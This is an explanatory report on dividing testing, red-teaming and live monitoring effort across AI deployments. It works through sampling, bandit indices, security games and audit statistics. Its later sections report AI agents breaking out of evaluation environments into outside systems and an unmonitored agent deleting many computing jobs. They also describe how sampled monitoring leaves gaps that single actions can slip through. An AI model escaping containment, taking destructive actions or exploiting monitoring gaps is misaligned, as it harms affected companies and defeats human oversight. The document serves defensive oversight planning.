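Neyman allocation requires each system's standard deviation, which nobody knows before testing. *Position* (2025), which argues for a more theoretical approach to AI evaluation, suggests running a small pilot and then using a Neyman split for the remaining runs. But a system with a 1% failure rate has a 90% chance of passing ten pilot runs. Its estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and it would get no more runs. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) avoids this by adding half a failure and half a success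 to each system's pilot results. Ten clean runs then count as a failure rate of 0.5 ÷ 11, or 4.5%, so the system still gets more runs.

Small pilots can still mislead. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a two-stage Neyman split can do worse than an equal one. Morikawa and colleagues found that methods that relied on a small pilot could perform more than ten times worse than the ideal allocation. Their method uses Thompson sampling to draw plausible standard deviations instead of plausible failure rates. On a real set of online comments, it reduced squared error by roughly 7–14% compared with equal allocation. This gain is modest, so an equal split is reasonable when a tester has little idea which system varies more.

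When runs differ in cost, Morikawa and colleagues divide each group's share by the square root of the cost per run. A system whose runs cost four times as much as the others' gets half as many runs, relative to the others, as it would if costs were equal.

### An index that each team can calculate

Thompson sampling requires comparing all the draws in one place. An index rule needs even less central information, because each team summarizes what it knows about its own deployment in a single number and a central office only has to find the highest.

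*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the best-known rule with a puzzle about opening boxes, and its figures fit a testing problem. Suppose a company's engineers have time for one repair this month and already know of one worth 10 units. They could also test two other deployments, a chatbot and an agent, and each test uses resources worth 1 unit. Testing the chatbot has a 50% chance of revealing a repair worth 14 units, and testing the agent has a 20% chance of revealing one worth 18. Otherwise, the test finds nothing.

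If the company could run only one test, it should test the chatbot, which gives an average of 11 units, compared with 10.6 for the agent. But it can run the other test if the first finds nothing, so it should start with the agent. That order gives an average of 11.4 units, compared with 11.3 for starting with the chatbot.

The Gittins index gives the right order without comparing whole sequences of tests. A deployment's index is how much the known repair would have to be worth for a test of that deployment to just break even. For the agent, this is the value *g* that solves

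0.2 × (18 − *g*) = 1,

which is 13. For the chatbot, 0.5 × (14 − *g*) = 1 gives 12. The company tests the agent first. If it finds the repair worth 18, it stops, because 18 is more than the chatbot's index. If it finds nothing, it tests the chatbot, because 12 is more than 10.

The agent's team can calculate its index value of 13 without knowing that the chatbot exists. Headquarters can therefore rank the deployments from the teams' index values alone, without collecting the probabilities behind them. This also requires far less calculation. Twenty deployments that can each be in ten conditions have 10²⁰ possible combinations, but the teams need to calculate only 200 index values in total.

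*Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) sets out the conditions under which always choosing the highest index gives the best possible average result. The company must work on one deployment at a time, a deployment must stay unchanged while nobody tests it, and results from one deployment must reveal nothing about another. The teams must also know the relevant probabilities, and the standard version gives less weight to later benefits.

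### Systems that change while nobody tests them

Deployments usually change over time as users find new uses for them, attackers learn, and staff add tools. In the 1980s Peter Whittle extended the index to cases like this. If the company received a payment for each week it left a deployment alone, the Whittle index would be the smallest payment that made leaving it alone as good as testing it. The index works like a cut-off value that each team calculates for its own deployment in its current condition.

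Suppose the coding agent causes 4 units of expected harm in the first week after a test, 8 in the second and so on, while the medical summariser causes 1, 2, 3 and so on. Testing and repairing either system resets its expected harm to the first-week level. The agent is now in its second week and the summariser in its fifth.

| Deployment | Weeks since last test | Harm this week | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|
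| Coding agent | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Medical summariser | 5 | 5 | 15 |

In this simple case the index equals all the harm since the last test: 4 + 8 = 12 for the agent and 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 for the summariser. We can check the 15 by supposing that the summariser's team is charged 15 units per test. Harm plus charges would then average (15 + 15) ÷ 5 = 6 units a week if the team tested every five weeks, and (21 + 15) ÷ 6 = 6 if it tested every six, so the team would be indifferent between testing now and waiting a week. The summariser should be tested first, although it is doing less harm this week, because the benefit of testing it lasts longer.

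Unlike the Gittins index, the Whittle index usually gives only an approximation to the best plan. Finding the exact best plan is intractable in general, according to Niño-Mora. The Whittle index also exists only if raising the reward for not testing a deployment never makes testing it more attractive, which can be hard to prove.

It has nevertheless worked in practice. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe its use by ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends recorded health messages to new and expectant mothers. Many stop listening, and health workers can call only a limited number each week. The researchers estimated how likely each woman was to start or stop listening, with and without a call, and the workers called those with the highest indices. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, this reduced the loss of listeners by 32% compared with no calls.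 Calling women in rotation reduced it by 5%, which could have been due to chance. The direct comparison between the two methods was less certain (p = 0.098).

Better predictions didn't automatically lead to better choices. A second trial, with 9,000 women, compared a model trained to predict listening accurately with one trained to produce good calling decisions. The first reduced the loss of listeners by 10% and the second by 31%. A company that estimates failure rates for an index should likewise judge those estimates by how much harm its tests remove. The index also isn't always the best rule. *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (2022) reports that another method outperformed it in experiments based on ARMMAN's data.

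### What model updates and shared models break

Health workers in the programme learn little about one woman by calling another. AI deployments are much less independent of each other, and they can change more abruptly.

A model update breaks the Gittins assumption that a deployment doesn't change while it isn't being tested, and it makes the counts in Thompson sampling out of date. Suppose a deployment has passed 98 runs out of 98, so its counts are 1 and 99 and its estimated failure rate is 1%. The supplier then replaces the model. Russo and colleagues discount old results by moving the counts back towards their starting values. If the company keeps 10% of the old evidence, the counts become 1 and 10.8 and the estimate rises to 8.5%, which makes the deployment more likely to be chosen for testing. The company has to judge what percentage to keep, since a minor patch calls for a smaller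 discount than a new model.

Whittle's index allows for change, provided the team knows how likely each change is. The team can estimate gradual drift from past records, but it has little basis for predicting when a supplier will replace a model or what the new one will do.

Both indices assume that each deployment's results and changes are independent of the others', which fails when deployments share a base model. Suppose the company in the repair example tests the chatbot first, because the agent's test environment isn't ready, and finds that the repair is worth 14. The agent's index is still 13, so under the rule the company would stop testing. But if both run on the same model, the discovery might raise the chance of finding the agent's flaw from 20% to 90%. The agent's index would then be 16.9, above 14, so the company should test it.

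The agent's team can't make that correction from its own data. The company can send every finding that might involve a base model to all the teams that use it, and have them recalculate before the next choice. It can also treat a test of the base model as a separate option with its own index. Neither step restores the guarantee of the best possible result, but both remove the most obvious errors. The contextual method in the airline trial is a third approach, because its statistical model uses failures in one scenario to revise the estimates for similar ones.

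Scully and Terenin show that the Gittins rule can fail when there is more than one way to act on the same option, because the better way may depend on which other options are available. For example, a team deciding between a quick benchmark and a month of red-teaming might choose differently if it knew how urgent the other deployments were. The index can still be a good guide, but the office may need to ask for more than one number.

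### Pooling runs across deployments

All 70 scenarios in the airline trial were for one agent, with one impact rule and one definition of failure. A company that wants to move test runs between deployments has to set a common impact rule and definition of failure for them.

Moving test runs between deployments as results arrive requires one impact scale, as any shared ranking does. The airline rule wouldn't be enough, because it gives every irreversible action a 5, whether the agent cancels a cheap ticket or deletes a customer database. Index values also need a common unit for harm and another for test effort.

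Failure must also be judged by comparable standards across deployments, as in any ranking by attack success rate. The airline agent failed if it departed from a reference answer, but a medical summary has no single correct wording. The medical team might count only errors that would mislead a doctor, while the coding team counts every deviation. The coding agent would then get more runs partly because its judge was stricter.

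Sequential allocation can make such errors harder to notice. Suppose the summariser fails in 30% of runs, but its judge misses four failures out of five. The recorded failure rate is 6%, so the method moves test runs to other deployments and gathers little of the evidence that would expose the mistake. People should check a sample of each judge's decisions before the company pools any runs, and the company should keep allocating a few runs at random afterwards.

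If the company can't yet agree on a scale, it can give each deployment a fixed number of runs and let that deployment's team use Thompson sampling to divide them among its scenarios. Scores then need to be consistent only within each deployment. The company can't move runs from the chat assistant to the coding agent this way, but each team still avoids wasting most of its runs on scenarios that never fail.

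## Reserving effort for random checks and live monitoring

Every ranking leaves some deployments with few checks or none, whether headquarters draws it up or each team makes its own. A company should still spend part of its effort on those deployments. People who want to misuse its systems may learn which deployments get few checks, and if the company has ranked a deployment too low, it won't find out unless somebody checks that deployment.

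### An attacker who knows the plan

Game theorists model this kind of attacker with a Stackelberg security game. A defender with too few guards to cover every target commits to a plan for placing them, and an attacker who has learned the plan picks one target. If the defender chooses at random which targets to guard each day, the attacker knows how likely each target is to be guarded but not where the guards will be that day.

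If the guard covers a target with probability *c*, an attack there costs the defender, on average,

*c* × (loss if guarded) + (1 − *c*) × (loss if unguarded).

The attacker makes the same calculation with their own gains and attacks wherever the average gain is highest.

Suppose a company has one monitor and two deployments. An attack on the coding agent does 10 units of damage if nobody is watching, and an attack on the chat assistant does 5. An attack on a watched deployment does no damage. The attacker wants to do as much damage as possible.

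| Time spent watching the agent | Average loss from an attack on the agent | Average loss from an attack on the assistant | Loss the company should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 67% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A company that works from a ranking always watches the agent, so the attacker attacks the assistant and the company loses 5. Watching the agent two-thirds of the time and the assistant the rest makes the two targets equally attractive and cuts the average loss to 3.3.

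The choice of days must be unpredictable. A fixed schedule of two days on the agent and one on the assistant gives the same shares, but an attacker who knows the schedule can attack the agent on the third day and cause the company a loss of 10. The shares needn't be secret, because the calculation assumes that the attacker knows them.

Random coverage is worse than a ranking when nobody is attacking. If failures are accidental and equally likely in either deployment, always watching the agent loses 2.5 units on average, while the two-thirds plan loses 3.3. A company should therefore randomise mainly to guard against deliberate misuse.

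The company can reduce its expected loss further if it knows what the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker would gain 8 from the assistant and only 4 from the agent. If the company watches the agent 35% of the time, the attacker expects to gain slightly more from attacking the assistant (2.8) than the agent (2.6), and the company's expected loss is only 1.75. But if the attacker actually wants to do the most damage, they will attack the agent, and the expected loss is 6.5.

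The "attacker" can also be a colleague who understates a deployment's risk to avoid testing. Suppose a team could avoid ten days of testing this way, but would face a 60-day delay if a random audit exposed the understatement. The team does better by being honest if the chance of an audit is above one in six.

### The proposal to use security games for AI

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using these games to assign reviewers before a model's release. The targets are areas of use such as coding, medicine and law. The guards are human experts and weaker language models, which differ in cost and skill. Each area has its own losses, because coding tasks may fail more often but a medical failure may do far more harm. The game determines how many reviewers each area gets, and the reviewers then red-team the model in their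 assigned areas. Kim and colleagues would repeat the exercise throughout deployment, and they suggest similar random audits of the human feedback that developers use in training.

The Los Angeles airport police, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service have all used security games to plan patrols. Kim and colleagues cite savings of more than $100 million for the US government. Kim's co-author Milind Tambe also co-wrote the papers on all three systems, but other researchers estimated the savings.

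Kim and colleagues report no trial on AI systems, and they acknowledge several gaps. A language model's tasks can't be fully listed the way an airport's terminals can, and some tasks combine several others. Nobody has a good way to set the losses so that they reflect rare disasters instead of average errors. Human and AI reviewers make different kinds of mistakes, and there is little data on how attackers choose targets. The game also assumes a very well-informed attacker. Kim and colleagues defend this as a cautious starting point, since a plan that works against someone who knows it should also work against someone who knows less.

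For now, a company would struggle to calculate its best coverage plan this way. It can still avoid the most obvious mistake, which is leaving a valuable deployment unwatched at predictable times.

### How attackers can upset a risk estimate

Standard risk assessment multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and the damage it would do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that this method works for earthquakes and equipment failures but not for people, who can react to the assessment. If attackers avoid whatever the defender ranks as most likely, the ranking becomes wrong. Attackers who are unsure what will work might instead copy the top entry, in which case the ranking comes true, as even a random one would.

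Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one attack and cut its deaths to 100,000, or split the defences and cut the deaths from either to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's better option, so a standard assessment would lead the defender to concentrate on B.

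Suppose, however, that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. The expected numbers of lives saved are then

concentrating on B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

splitting the defences: (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000.

If the attacker couldn't learn much in advance, it would be better to concentrate on B, because splitting the defences would save only 480,000. The best plan therefore depends on what the attacker can find out, which the standard formula doesn't include.

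Past attacks can be misleading too. Brown and Cox give these invented records.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both groups, and A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because elite attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against A. If that pushed attackers towards B, each group's success rate would roughly double. The same pattern could appear in a company's logs if skilled attackers mostly try its coding agent while amateurs try its chatbot.

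Brown and Cox recommend choosing the plan with the least bad worst case across everything the attacker might know. The two-thirds plan is based on similar reasoning, since any other split gives the attacker a better target. Brown and Cox's examples are all hypothetical, so they show that standard assessment can fail badly against an adversary, but not how often it does.

### Rankings that confirm themselves

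In a security game, there is no reason to check a deployment that really is unimportant. Suppose the company adds an internal search tool, and an attack on it would do 1 unit of damage. The monitor should never watch it, because an attacker can already do 3.3 units of damage elsewhere. The search tool is worth checking only because the estimate of 1 unit may be wrong.

The company may never discover the error from its own records. Suppose the coding agent and the chat assistant each fail in 5% of sessions, and reviewers can read 100 sessions a week. The agent ranks higher for risk, so in the first week they read 60 of its sessions and 40 of the assistant's, and find three failures by the agent and two by the assistant. From then on they review only the deployment with more recorded failures, which is always the agent. After ten weeks they will have recorded about 48 failures for the agent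 and two for the assistant, although both fail at the same rate.

Police can make the same mistake. If they patrol one of two equally law-abiding districts more heavily, they will record more offences there, which will seem to justify the extra patrols.

Dividing failures by the number of sessions reviewed removes most of the distortion, since 48 in 960 and 2 in 40 are both 5%. But a deployment that nobody reviews has no failure rate to compare, and small samples can still mislead. There was a 13% chance that the assistant's 40 sessions would contain no failures. A company that relied on failure rates would then have had no reason to review the assistant again.

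Two AI developers had serious failures in 2026 in places they were monitoring less closely. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a research environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest (internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs) and did not cover every run with tools. OpenAI's later technical report described the focus more narrowly, as internal coding rather than research. The company believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody can test that claim directly.

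Anthropic had built up its monitoring of internal coding agents, but it admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. As a result, its models' earliest break-in during Irregular's tests went unnoticed for about three months. The office of US Rep. Casar objected in a follow-up letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

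These cases show that developers misjudged where to look. They don't measure how strongly the records collected under a ranking reinforce that ranking, which would require comparing those records with a random sample.

### Sampling deployments from the bottom of the list

A company can take such a sample by choosing low-ranked deployments at random and checking them properly. If all *n* of them pass, the largest share of faulty deployments that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the *u* that solves

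(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Deployments checked, all clean | Share that could still be faulty |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If 26% were faulty, ten random checks would all come back clean about 5% of the time. So ten clean checks offer little reassurance, while 60 offer a reasonable amount. (The limits are lower when the group is small enough for the sample to cover much of it.)

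The formula assumes that a check always finds the fault. If checks find only half of the faults, up to about 10% of the deployments could still be faulty after 60 clean checks. The checks should therefore be more thorough than the light ones that low-ranked deployments normally get.

In the earlier example, a company's 200 deployments need 680 evaluator-days of checks, and 100 of the deployments are in the lowest tier. Giving 20 of those a random three-day check each year would add 60 days, or about 9%. If the checks found no faults for three years, the company could be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the tier was faulty, provided the deployments hadn't changed. They probably would have, so the early results would count for less.

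The random sample also tests the ranking. Suppose the same three-day check finds serious faults in 30% of top-tier deployments. If it finds them in 5% of the random sample, the ranking separates the two groups well. If it finds them in 25%, the scoring factors need to be reviewed.

A small portfolio can't support a sample of 60, but the company with four deployments could still assign one of its six blocks by drawing lots. The five best blocks remove 92 units. The sixth would go to A, B, C or D with equal chances, where it would remove 8, 7, 10 or 1, an average of 6.5. The expected total would fall by 3.5 units, from 102 to 98.5. That is a modest loss for a chance to discover, for example, that the internal search tool can read everyone's salary. The draw would raise the expected total for the year only if a block on the search tool were really worth more than 15 units. Otherwise, any benefit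 would have to come from better rankings in later years.

### How to divide live monitoring

Pre-release tests can miss serious failures, however a company chooses the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not show that its models had problems as severe as those behind the break-ins. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

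People can't read everything a popular deployment does, so companies usually monitor in stages. Suppose a deployment handles a million sessions a week, of which 100 are harmful. A light automatic filter checks every session and flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. A slower automated reviewer then examines the flagged sessions and sends people 95% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

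| Stage | Sessions checked | Harmful sessions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Light filter | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Automated review | about 10,100 | 90 |
| Human review | about 136 | about 86 |

If people instead read 136 sessions chosen at random, they would have only about a 1% chance of seeing even one harmful session.

They should still read some sessions that the filter didn't flag, because every later stage depends on the filter. If an update made the filter overlook a new kind of failure that occurred in 1% of sessions, a random sample of 500 would almost certainly include an example. The same sample would have only about a 0.5% chance of including one of the ten harmful sessions that the filter normally misses. To measure rare misses, engineers can plant known examples of harmful behaviour and count how many the filter flags. OpenAI is adding automated tests of this general kind to check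 whether its security controls work.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported covering

In the staged system that OpenAI announced in August 2026, the first filters inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. The company requires this monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools. OpenAI says its broader goal is "covering all workloads where the model is connected to tools". Any connected tool would then be enough to require monitoring, so this decision would not depend on ranking workloads.

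The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule matters as much as the coverage because it sets a default for when people are unsure.

Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had extended its offline monitoring, which reviews records after the event, to most other forms of internal use of its frontier agents. The personal blog ai.rud.is gives more detailed figures in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's report covering February to July. The last column below, calculated separately, shows how often something would have to happen for a random sample of that size to have a 95% chance of including it.

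| Internal traffic | Share monitored | Occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent software | All | 1 |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Other extended reasoning with signs of tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | about 15,000 |

A second stage removes false alarms and sends about 50 cases a week to people, according to ai.rud.is.

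These monitors generally check a larger share of the traffic that looks riskier, which is a sensible way to combine a ranking with sampling. But some use isn't monitored at all. In one case that ai.rud.is describes, unmonitored agents were working on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources when one of them deleted a large number of jobs, and the company found out only because of the deletion. Where Anthropic samples 0.2% of traffic, it can detect only repeated behavior, and would miss a single disastrous action 499 times out of 500. Even complete offline monitoring can't stop an action that has already happened, so a company needs live checks on all traffic where one action could do irreversible harm. Anthropic has since built a classifier for its test environments that can block an attempted escape before the action runs, then end the task and alert a person.

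### Signs that an allocation is failing

Incidents in the lowest tier are the clearest warning, though one or two may be bad luck. Suppose a company expects that tier to produce 5% of its incidents, but it produces five of the last 20. If the expectation were right, five or more would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The company should also ask who discovered the incidents. If customers or journalists reported most of them, the company's own checks are probably in the wrong places.

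A ranking is also unreliable if small changes in its weights reorder it. In the four-deployment portfolio, the order stays the same under any combination of 20% changes in the weights for money, records and injuries. But if the weight for money rises 30% and the weight for records falls 30%, the coding agent ranks above the chat assistant, 98 to 94. This matters only if the company would assign testers differently under the new order.

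Checks that never change a decision are hard to notice because the testers still look busy. Suppose a company expects each check to have a 10% chance of leading to a repair, a delay or a restriction. Forty checks would produce no such change only about 1.5% of the time. If that happens, the systems may be safer than the company thought, the tests may be too easy, or managers may be ignoring the results. Planting a known fault can show whether the tests are too easy, and comparing past findings with later decisions can show whether managers ignored them.

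In late May, before the Hugging Face breach, an internal team at OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates the alert to 27 June, about two weeks before the breach. More monitoring would have helped little if nobody was required to act on what it found.

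Anthropic had a related problem by spring 2026. It was producing training environments for its models faster than its systems could vet them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April the company froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated those only after fixing them. A growing queue of unreviewed warnings suggests that a company has put too much effort into detection and too little into review and repair.
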